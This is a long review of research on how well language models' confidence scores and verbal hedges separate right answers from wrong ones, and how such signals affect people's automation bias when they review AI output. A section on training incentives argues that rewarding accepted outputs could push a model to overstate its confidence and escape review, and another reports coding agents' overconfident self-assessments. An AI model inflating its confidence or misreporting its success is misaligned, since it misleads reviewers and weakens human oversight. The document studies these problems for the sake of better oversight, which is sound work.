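A lack of information can't explain the poor result with graded messages at 90%, because a student who treated "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe" would have had exactly the binary version. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused stress and confusion, but confusion about the doubtful images alone would not explain so large a loss. Only 16 of every 100 images carried one of the two doubtful messages, and a student who guessed at random on those and followed the clear messages on the rest would have reached a d′ of about 2.4. The students must also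 have overruled many of the clear messages, which were right for 80 of the other 84 images.

This is weak evidence against grading in general, because each reliability group had only six people. Zhou also recruited 21 students but analysed only 18, and explains just one of the three exclusions, that of a student who was less accurate than the detector. Zhou recommends graded messages for less reliable detectors and binary ones for reliable detectors. The recommendation for less reliable detectors has little support, since grading made no significant difference at 70% or 80% reliability.

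An experiment with 110 people, reported by Li and Steyvers (2025) in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-assisted Decision Making*, gave more favourable results. Participants watched moving dots in four colours and chose the most common colour. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence from 0 to 100, and could change their own answer. In four groups the AI was right 66% of the time, but the discrimination of its confidence scores differed, with AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.99. A fifth group had a less accurate AI with excellent discrimination.

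| AI accuracy | AUROC of its confidence | People before advice | People after advice | Best simple strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The last column uses Li and Steyvers' formula for an ideal user who can't tell which of their own answers are doubtful. Such a user accepts the AI's answer when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise keeps their own. People who know when they are unsure can do better, so the column is not a strict upper limit.

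People's accuracy rose with the AUROC and stayed within four points of this benchmark, so in this task the signal mostly determined how accurate people could be. The less accurate AI with an AUROC of 0.99 helped people significantly more than the 66%-accurate AIs with AUROCs of 0.89 or below. A developer may therefore help users more by improving a model's confidence scores than by making its answers slightly more accurate. At an AUROC of 0.76, however, people finished only two points above the group whose AI gave meaningless confidence scores, although they had started two points below it.

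Feedback may be one reason why people used these scores so much better than Zhou's students used the graded messages. Li and Steyvers showed the correct answer after every trial, so participants could learn how accurate the AI was at a given confidence. Zhou's students practiced on ten images, and Zhou mentions no feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer tested feedback directly and found that it closed about half the gap between students' results and the best possible result with the strong aid, but made no difference with the weak one.

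## How well do AI models' confidence signals separate right answers from wrong ones?

Li and Steyvers could choose how well their AI's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Published AUROCs for real language models cover almost the same range, from 0.52 for an agent doing simulated household tasks to 0.96 for short trivia questions. The AUROC depends on the task, the model and the method used to get a confidence score.

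### Four ways to get a confidence score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each one, it calculates a probability for every possible token. For a multiple-choice question, these probabilities give a confidence score almost directly. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) took the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token and rescaled them to add up to one. If A had a probability of 0.60 and B, C and D had 0.20 between them, the confidence in A would be 0.60 ÷ 0.80, or 75%.

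This score takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway. But companies often don't release them for commercial models, according to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The method also works less well for longer answers, because token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is, and a true statement can have many wordings. If each of an answer's 20 tokens has a probability of 95%, the whole answer has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or 36%, while the average per token is still 95%. Neither number is the chance that the answer is right. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested both kinds of score on multiple-choice questions with a small reasoning model. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.58 for whole-answer probabilities and 0.38 for per-token averages.

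Researchers can avoid the wording problem by showing the model its own answer and asking whether that answer is true or false. The confidence score, P(True), is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". This takes one extra short query and still requires access to token probabilities. In the same test, P(True) had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.32 to 0.34, which is better but still large.

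The simplest method, which works with any model, is to ask for a number. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. But the model generates the number as text, so it can depend on how the request is phrased. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked for confidence in the same answers using equivalent prompts. The scores changed by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. A reviewer who checks everything below 80% would check a slightly different set of answers if the prompt were reworded.

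When token probabilities are available, developers can compute a finer confidence score than the number a model states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, models stated confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, and the researchers averaged the values of all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each. If the model gave "9" a probability of 70% and "8" a probability of 30%, the score would be 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.92. Someone who saw only the written digit would not know how the probability was split.

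A third approach is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Ten samples take roughly ten times as much computation as one. Someone also has to decide whether two answers match, which is easy for a date and hard for an essay. The method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. Meyer and colleagues asked two models 100 trivia questions and compared each answer with three extra samples. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all the samples agreed with the wrong answer. An error with unanimous support can at best tie with the right answers. Even if agreement ranked the other five errors below every right answer, this model's AUROC could be no higher than (5 × 1 + 4 × ½) ÷ 9, or about 0.78. The actual figure was about 0.77.

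The last method uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. A developer records the activations while the model answers questions with known answers, then trains the probe to predict which of the model's answers were right. Probes take little computing power to run, but training them requires marked answers, and they need access to the network's internals. They may also fail on tasks unlike those in the training set. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested six probes on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and found AUROCs from 0.62 for the first layer to 0.84 for a middle layer. The main probe, which read the last layer, reached 0.805. This figure is fairer than 0.84 because picking the best of six results afterwards makes the method look better than it is.

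### How stated confidence has improved since 2022

Kadavath and colleagues began much of this research in 2022 with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. According to *Certainty robustness* (2026), they found that sufficiently large models could predict, to some extent, when their answers were right. However, after a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kapoor and colleagues as showing that this further training distorts the model's internal probabilities, and they give this as another reason to ask models to state their confidence as a number.

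The best models now state informative confidence levels, but some models still don't. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were "unknowable", such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing every answer and always stating 25% confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models at the time, at 0.367. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, and GPT-5 did better with standard or high reasoning effort than with low.

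The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so similar scores can come from confidence that differs in how informative it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been 0.827 × 0.173, or 0.143, so varying its confidence improved the score by 0.040. A volunteer who answered the same questions, with internet access and a minute for each, was right on only 70.5% but had a Brier score of 0.105. Stating 70.5% every time would have given the volunteer a score of 0.208, so varying their confidence improved it by 0.103, more than twice the model's improvement.

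The comparison included only one person, who presumably knew which answers they had managed to look up. The models also lost points on the unknowable questions, where their stated confidence tended to be 25% even though their guesses were right much more often than that. Still, the comparison suggests that a model can match a person's Brier score without being as good at recognising its own mistakes.

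### AUROC varies with the method and the questions

The table shows AUROCs for questions with short answers.

| Source | Model and questions | Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | Two models, 100 trivia questions | Stated confidence | 0.94 and 0.96 |
| Meyer and colleagues | Same | Agreement with three extra samples | 0.77 and 0.79 |
| Steyvers and colleagues | GPT-4o, 336 trivia questions | P(True) | 0.78 |
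| Steyvers and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, 350 exam questions each | Token probabilities | 0.75 for both |
| *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* | Gemma 3 4B, 57% answered correctly | Stated confidence | 0.55 |
| *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* | Same | Spread of token probabilities | 0.70 |
| *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* | Same | Main probe | 0.805 |

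Stated confidence produced both the best and the worst results. Gemma 3 4B gave almost 98% of its answers top confidence, so its stated confidence could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. The two models that Meyer and colleagues tested did far better, but they made only nine and eight errors. With nine errors, each one accounts for a ninth of the AUROC. If one error had ranked in the middle of the right answers instead of below them all, the AUROC would have been about 0.06 lower.

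*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten repeated samples. That figure seems to come from counting how many samples matched the answer key, which an overseer would not have.

The choice of questions affects AUROC too. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover the whole range of model confidence fairly evenly. A perfectly calibrated score spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83, so GPT-4o's 0.78 is not far below what perfect calibration would give on such questions. The same model could have a quite different AUROC on a company's everyday questions, even if its confidence were equally well calibrated.

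No method did well on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three signals from GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement among samples correlated most strongly with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). Stated confidence did best on a different measure, the average error rate as one accepts more and more of the answers. With only 50 questions, any of these differences could be due to chance. The model got nearly all of 50 mathematics competition problems wrong, and it gave a usable confidence figure for only three of them, averaging 92%.

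### Long answers, code and multi-step work

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, so a single confidence score doesn't show which claims a reviewer should check. One solution is to score each claim separately. When Meyer and colleagues checked 100 claims from biographies scored this way, confidence was only modestly higher for claims that the evidence supported than for claims that it contradicted. The test was small and exploratory, but its results were much less encouraging than their trivia results for the same kind of signal.

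Code is easier to check because developers can run tests, yet coding agents are poor at predicting the results. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked three models to estimate the chances of success on 100 programming tasks. The tasks each required changes to about four files, and leading models at the time completed only 23% to 44% of them. All three models were overconfident. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before the work began averaged 99%, so they could distinguish almost nothing between hard and easy tasks. The models' estimates were best calibrated when they reviewed the finished work adversarially.

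Agents were also 5.5 times as likely to predict success confidently on a task that failed as to doubt a task that succeeded. Overconfidence is the worse error for a reviewer who checks only the doubtful work, because the reviewer misses confident failures, while unnecessary doubts only waste time.

An agent's average confidence per step can greatly overstate its chance of completing a long task. If each of 20 steps has a 97% chance of being right, and the agent can't recover from a mistake, the chance of success is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) argues that methods designed for single answers miss this kind of compounding. The steps also aren't independent, because an early mistake can cause later ones. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that such errors often build up without the agent detecting them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026)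 distinguishes the uncertainty of any prediction from the uncertainty that comes from interacting with tools and an environment.

Training on real outcomes can help confidence signals separate success from failure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested this on simulated household tasks. Before training, an agent's confidence during an attempt had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than chance. Training raised it to about 0.69. After adjustment for other variables, the rise was smaller, from 0.53 to about 0.63, and it disappeared at one stage of training.

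Even with the improved signal, an overseer could not skip many checks. Among the 5% of steps where the trained agent was most confident of success, the success rate was 31%, up from 14% before training. The rate was still low because success was rare to begin with.

### How often models guess when they don't know

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. This signal is binary, and its threshold is inside the model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully right, including refusals. A model that always guesses when it doesn't know the answer scores close to 100%, and one that always declines in those cases scores zero.

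Current models differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports late-October rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Rates can change quickly between models from the same company. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. It then rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra.

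The hallucination rate alone doesn't show how many wrong answers a user will see, because that also depends on how much the model knows. The next table gives estimates of that number, based on the published accuracy figures, hallucination rates and net scores (right answers minus wrong ones).

| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
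|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 18 | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 24% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most right answers, but about a quarter of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gives 10 fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones, which makes it the better choice if an unnoticed error does more harm than a missing answer.

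Carbon's low error rate is evidence that it can discriminate between questions it would get right and those it would get wrong, and is not just the result of a strict threshold. If Carbon had declined questions at random, it would have been right on about 93% of all the questions when made to answer every one. No model on the leaderboard is right on more than 68%, so Carbon's refusals must fall mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

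### Confident errors and unfamiliar tasks

High-confidence errors are the most dangerous for an overseer, because a reviewer who trusts the score will not check them. ffrench-Constant and colleagues make the same point, noting that a model that is wrong with low confidence can still be useful. The Brier score penalizes high-confidence errors more heavily. A wrong answer given at 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the total before averaging, about three times as much as one given at 55%.

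A model can have a respectable AUROC and still make some errors with high confidence. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 80 have lower confidence than every right answer and 20 have higher confidence than every right answer. The AUROC is 0.80, but a reviewer who starts with the least confident outputs would have to check every right answer before reaching the last 20 errors. The unanimous mistakes in the trivia test were similar, because the agreement signal gave a reviewer no reason to check them. Developers who report an AUROC should also report how many errors remain among the most confident outputs.

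Confidence scores also tend to be less reliable on unfamiliar tasks, as in the drop in AUROC that Grimbly found between English and African languages. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* reports a similar problem with calibration, even after the researchers trained models to give better confidence scores. They averaged each model's stated confidence across repeated samples with the same final answer. Training reduced the ECE from 0.18 to 0.10 on familiar kinds of task, and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar ones, which is about as bad as it had been on familiar tasks before training.

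An overseer might not notice if a model's confidence scores become less reliable on a new kind of task, because "90%" looks the same as it did on the old one. Last year's accuracy on answers given 90% confidence is reassuring only if this year's tasks are similar.

### Training can distort a model's account of itself

The training that shapes an AI model's answers also shapes its stated confidence. In the Gemma experiment, a probe of the model's activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.805, while the model's stated confidence scored 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The activations therefore contained useful information about errors that the stated confidence did not convey.

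Training meant to improve a model's stated confidence can make it worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an attempt to teach a model to state the confidence implied by how often its repeated answers agree. Almost all the training examples had high confidence, so the model's best strategy was to state 95% for every question. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem in their benchmark, where the stated probabilities may partly reflect how a model follows instructions.

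Training can also reward a model for overstating its confidence, even if nobody intends this and the model plans no deception. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If training penalises it by the Brier score, stating 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.24 and stating 95% gives 0.36, so training favours the accurate number. But if training instead gives the model one point for every output that a reviewer accepts, and reviewers accept anything with a stated confidence above 90% without looking, then stating 60% leads to a review and an expected reward of 0.6, while stating 95% earns the full point.

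That is an argument about incentives, not an experimental result. It suggests that developers should keep the confidence score separate from any reward for getting outputs accepted. A probe is less exposed to this pressure than a confidence number the model states, as long as developers don't use the probe's score as a reward. But further training changes the activations a probe reads, so developers would need to retest it after each round.

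### What readers infer from the wording

Many people who use a language model never see a confidence score and have to judge its answers from the text. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people do this in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, but not its internal confidence, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The first part of the study, with 122 people, used the models' ordinary explanations.

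| Model and type of question | AUROC of the model's internal confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. In the earlier example of 200 checks on 1,000 outputs, a gap this size would mean finding about 29 of the 100 errors instead of about 50. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, so specialists might do better. When participants rejected a model's multiple-choice answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's.

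In the second part, the other 179 people read explanations that the researchers had varied in wording and length. Each opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose strongly with each step up in stated certainty. It also rose with length, even though longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The median long explanation from GPT-3.5 was 115 words and the median short one was 34.

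The researchers assigned these phrases without regard to the model's internal confidence, so "I am sure" was no evidence that an answer was right, but readers believed it anyway. A model that habitually writes in a confident tone could therefore mislead people just as easily.

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether accurate wording would help by selecting the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. Participants' estimates in these cases were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones, for all three models. This was a reanalysis of existing responses, so it doesn't show how people would react to a model whose wording they had learned to rely on. The matching phrases also didn't make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate; participants rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better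 one.

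## Does showing AI confidence reduce automation bias?

Automation bias shows up in the answers people finally give. A confidence display reduces it only if they accept fewer of the AI's errors.

Average agreement with the AI can't show whether a confidence display reduces automation bias. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and people accept 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, so they agree with it in 86 cases. If a confidence display cuts their acceptance of wrong answers to 40%, agreement falls to 80 cases and people avoid six errors. But agreement also falls to 80 if they still accept 70% of the wrong answers and reject six more right ones.

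### Trust follows the score

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 people, the workers made their own prediction and then chose whether to submit it or the AI's. Half of the workers also saw a confidence score, which gave the AI's chance of being right in the form "8 times out of 10". The scores were well calibrated, and the experimenters drew equal numbers of cases from each ten-point band of confidence between 50% and 100%.

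Without the AI's confidence scores, workers switched to its prediction about equally often at every confidence level. With the scores, they switched more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch less often when it was below 60%. This held even for workers who had to decide whether to use the AI's prediction without seeing it. Zhang and colleagues call the effect trust calibration. But the scores did not make the final predictions more accurate. The results aren't broken down by whether the AI was right, so they don't show how many wrong predictions workers accepted.

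Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, did separate right from wrong recommendations. In their studies, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was about as accurate as they were. On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. But everyone who saw the AI's answer also saw its confidence, so the experiment can't show whether the confidence contributed to this gain.

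Some groups also saw an explanation of the AI's answer. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations of the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an average can hide automation bias.

### Low confidence can make people doubt right answers too

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included the comparison that Bansal and colleagues lacked. One group saw only the AI's answer to each LSAT question, and another also saw the probability it gave to every option. Two more groups saw explanations, written by the AI or by experts. Each group had 20 people, who each answered ten questions, six of which the AI got right. The table also gives results for two groups who solved visual puzzles, again with an AI that was right 60% of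 the time.

| Task | What people saw with the AI's answer | Used its right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT | The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Puzzles | The AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |

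On the LSAT questions, people who saw the probabilities corrected 28 of the AI's 80 wrong answers, compared with 22 for people who saw only its answer. They also used 66 of its 120 right answers, compared with 75 for the other group. The probabilities therefore seem to have made people more sceptical of the AI in general, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, though differences this small could be due to chance. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found the same pattern with its two confidence grades.

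On the puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected more than twice as many AI errors as people who saw explanations. This difference was not quite statistically significant, and the two groups saw answers from different AI models, whose errors may not have been equally easy to spot. No presentation format made people significantly more accurate on the puzzles than showing the AI's answer alone.

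Explanations worked much better on the LSAT questions than on the puzzles, and better than they had in Bansal and colleagues' study. A logical argument in words may be easier to check against an LSAT question than against a visual pattern. Even so, people who saw the AI's explanations left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

People don't always respond to low confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people who answered questions with AI partners and found that confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to the AI's answer. The effect of confidence depended substantially on the quality of the AI's explanations. The workers in the income experiment could judge the AI only by its confidence score, which may be why they followed the score so closely.

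*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked only at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers made people more accurate on the 46 questions it got right, but had no significant effect on the 76 it got wrong. The study calls this asymmetry over-reliance. It doesn't meet the stricter definition, because people did not do significantly worse than they did without help. But seeing the AI's second choice did little to protect them from its errors.

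### Accepting more errors can still raise accuracy

If people trust an AI more when its confidence is high, they will accept more of its high-confidence errors, but they can still become more accurate. Suppose that in 100 high-confidence cases with two possible answers, the AI is right 95% of the time and a person 80%, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 23 cases, and the AI is right in 19 of those. If the person switches to the AI's answer in half of the disagreements, their accuracy rises to 87.5%, but they give up two right answers for wrong ones. Always switching doubles these AI-caused errors to four and raises the person's accuracy to 95%.

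The review tasks used by Bansal and colleagues had a similar structure. The AI made eight errors in 50 reviews, and only one of them was in the half where its confidence was highest. A person could therefore accept 25 answers at the cost of one error and read the other 25 reviews closely. Some people did roughly this. Of 409 participants whose comments the researchers analysed, 90 mentioned using the confidence score, and 24 of those described a fixed threshold. One wrote, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." (Marvin was the AI.)

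The experiment included only one high-confidence error per set of reviews, so it could hardly measure how often people accept such errors. Most research on well-calibrated scores has the same problem, because better calibration leaves fewer confident errors to study. The plant's red alarms were also seldom false. Experiments with deliberately misleading scores provide clearer evidence.

### What people do when the scores are wrong

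In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people notice that an AI is overconfident and correct for it. An AI told 200 participants which colour was most common in a display of moving dots, and gave its confidence to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was right and were then told whether it was. Unknown to them, each colour had the same number of dots, so they could succeed only by learning what the confidence scores meant. The AI was right half the time.

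For one group, the best policy was to believe the AI when its confidence was above 50%. The other groups saw scores that were too high, scores that were too low, or reversed scores, where high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

| Scores | Best threshold for believing the AI | Accuracy in first 10 trials | Accuracy in last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | above 50% | 62% | 86% |
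| Overconfident | above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | below 50% | 42% | 69% |

At first, the AI's overconfidence made people accept more of its errors. In the first ten trials, participants believed 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, compared with 48% for the standard AI. By the last ten trials, the figures were 19% and 18%.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a model in which people convert the stated confidence into their own estimate of the AI's accuracy:

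log odds of their estimate = b + w × log odds of the stated confidence

Here b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its scores. Participants began with an average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69, so a typical person would take a stated 50% to mean about 65%, and a stated 70% to mean about 77%. With the overconfident AI, answers shown at 70% were right only about a quarter of the time. Each time a person learns whether an answer was right, b and w change in proportion to the gap between their estimate and the outcome. If the learning rate is 0.2, a wrong answer shown at 70% lowers the person's estimate for the next answer shown at 70% from 77% to about 72%, so it takes many errors to bring the estimate down to a quarter.

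Reversed scores were much harder to learn. Of the participants who saw them, 44% were still right on at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. According to the model, these people had learned to ignore the scores but not to reverse them.

The conditions for learning were much better than in most real work. Participants got feedback on every answer and saw about 25 errors in 50 trials. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer would have to see about 500 answers, and learn whether each was right, to encounter as many errors. The confidence scores also separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly (d′ = 4, or an AUROC above 0.99), so participants only had to find the right threshold. Language models' scores are usually much less informative, and a reviewer who accepts confident answers without checking gets no feedback on them.

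None of the groups saw calibrated scores. Even in the standard group, an answer shown with 70% confidence was almost certain to be right. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can learn from frequent feedback how high a score should be before they rely on the answer, but it doesn't show that calibration is unnecessary.

Some displayed scores aren't probabilities of being right. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a fact-checking system that labelled claims true or false and gave a "certainty" for each verdict. It labelled one claim "False" with 31% certainty. This would make no sense as a probability, because a system that gave "False" only a 31% chance should have chosen "True". The certainty came from entropy, which measures how evenly the model's probability was split between the two verdicts. If the score were one minus the entropy in bits,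 31% would mean that the model gave "False" a probability of about 82%, and a user who read the score as a probability would doubt the verdict far too much.

### Hedges in words

Chatbots more often express doubt in words than in numbers. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested how such wording affects people's answers. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. One group had no AI, and another saw AI answers without hedges. In two more groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but…") and impersonal for the other ("There is uncertainty, but…"). The AI was right on four of the eight questions. The table shows how often people's final answers were right.

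| Group | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% | 74% |
| AI without hedges | 89% | 33% | 64% |
| Impersonal hedges | 89% | 40% | 68% |
| First-person hedges | 90% | 48% | 73% |

The second row shows over-reliance in the strict sense. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answers were right half as often as people who had no AI. First-person hedges restored almost half of the lost accuracy, without making people less accurate when the AI was right. Impersonal hedges helped less, and their effect on overall accuracy was not significant.

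The experimenters added the hedges at random, so the hedges could not have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They improved accuracy by making people more cautious, which helps when half of the answers are wrong. With the impersonal wording, a hedge raised people's accuracy on the AI's wrong answers from 33% to 48%, but lowered it on right answers from 95% to 83%. Given these effects, hedging improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right on fewer than about 57% of the hedged answers. For the first-person wording, the limit is about 69%. These limits are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that a model should not hedge answers that are probably right.

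The two wordings also had different effects on how people handled answers without hedges. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people who never saw a hedge. The first-person group seem to have become warier of the AI in general, and they were less willing to use the system in future. The impersonal group were right 33% of the time, the same as people who never saw a hedge. There was no sign in either group that hedging some answers made people trust the others more.

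*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different expressions of confidence. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I am sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". They clearly treat such phrases as grades of confidence, but the grades are imprecise. People relied on 68% of answers that began "I'm fairly sure it's", 16 points more than with "I'm pretty sure it's", although few speakers would intend a difference between the two.

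A number avoids this ambiguity, but Kim and colleagues had no group that saw numbers, so their experiment can't show whether words or numbers reduce automation bias more. Bartlett and McCarley compared the two in experiments with coloured dots and found little difference. In its design guidance, Microsoft groups "I am 60% confident that…" and "I'm not sure, but it seems…" under the same technique. Microsoft warns that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's actual users.

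### Do people look at the evidence?

Final answers don't show whether someone checked the AI's work or guessed that it was wrong, so some newer experiments also recorded what people looked at. In the medical experiment, people without AI reported relying on their own internet search for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people who saw the AI's answers without hedges. This is automation bias in its original sense, because the AI's answer replaced a search. The people without AI were also more accurate and faster, taking 1.6 minutes per question instead of 2.1.

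Hedges partly reversed the drop in searching. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Impersonal hedges led people to spend 23 seconds longer on a question, while the increase for first-person hedges was smaller and not statistically significant. People in the first-person group did not click on the AI's sources significantly more often when it hedged.

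Participants' reports of how often they checked sources were also unreliable. Across the groups with AI, people said they had read the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, but they clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some seem to have judged the sources by their titles. So a company that asks reviewers how often they check an AI's work may get an answer about twice the true figure.

The 208 people in the fact-checking experiment checked much more. For each of eight claims, they decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and could open two documents the verdict was based on. The experimenters varied whether the verdict was right and whether the system's certainty was high or low. Some people also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the uncertainty. Warren and colleagues found that 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never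 opened any. People rated these documents as more useful than the verdict, the certainty or the explanation.

The documents were one click away and there was little else to do, which probably made people more likely to check. The task also asked people to judge the AI's verdict, whereas the medical experiment only asked them for an answer. However, everyone in the fact-checking experiment saw the certainty score, so the experiment can't show whether the score itself encouraged checking.

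A low score may prompt someone to check, but finding the error also depends on what they check against. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to verify facts that an AI had extracted from science articles, and 30% of the facts were wrong. People were given the full article, its three most relevant paragraphs, or an AI-written explanation. Those with the paragraphs worked faster than those with the full article and were about as accurate. Those with the explanations were also fast, but they accepted more of the AI's answers and detected fewer errors. The study didn't include confidence scores, but a reviewer who responds to a low score by asking the same AI to explain itself may gain very little protection against errors.

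### Time pressure makes the errors larger

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured automation bias in 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They worked alone first and repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In each session, they had a time limit for half the images.

The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but they sometimes replaced correct estimates with wrong ones after seeing the AI's. This happened at a rate of about 7%, compared with 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. The AI may not have caused all of these reversals, since an expert can judge the same image differently two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without the AI's help.

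Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, because the experts moved closer to the AI's estimate. A common measure of this movement is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

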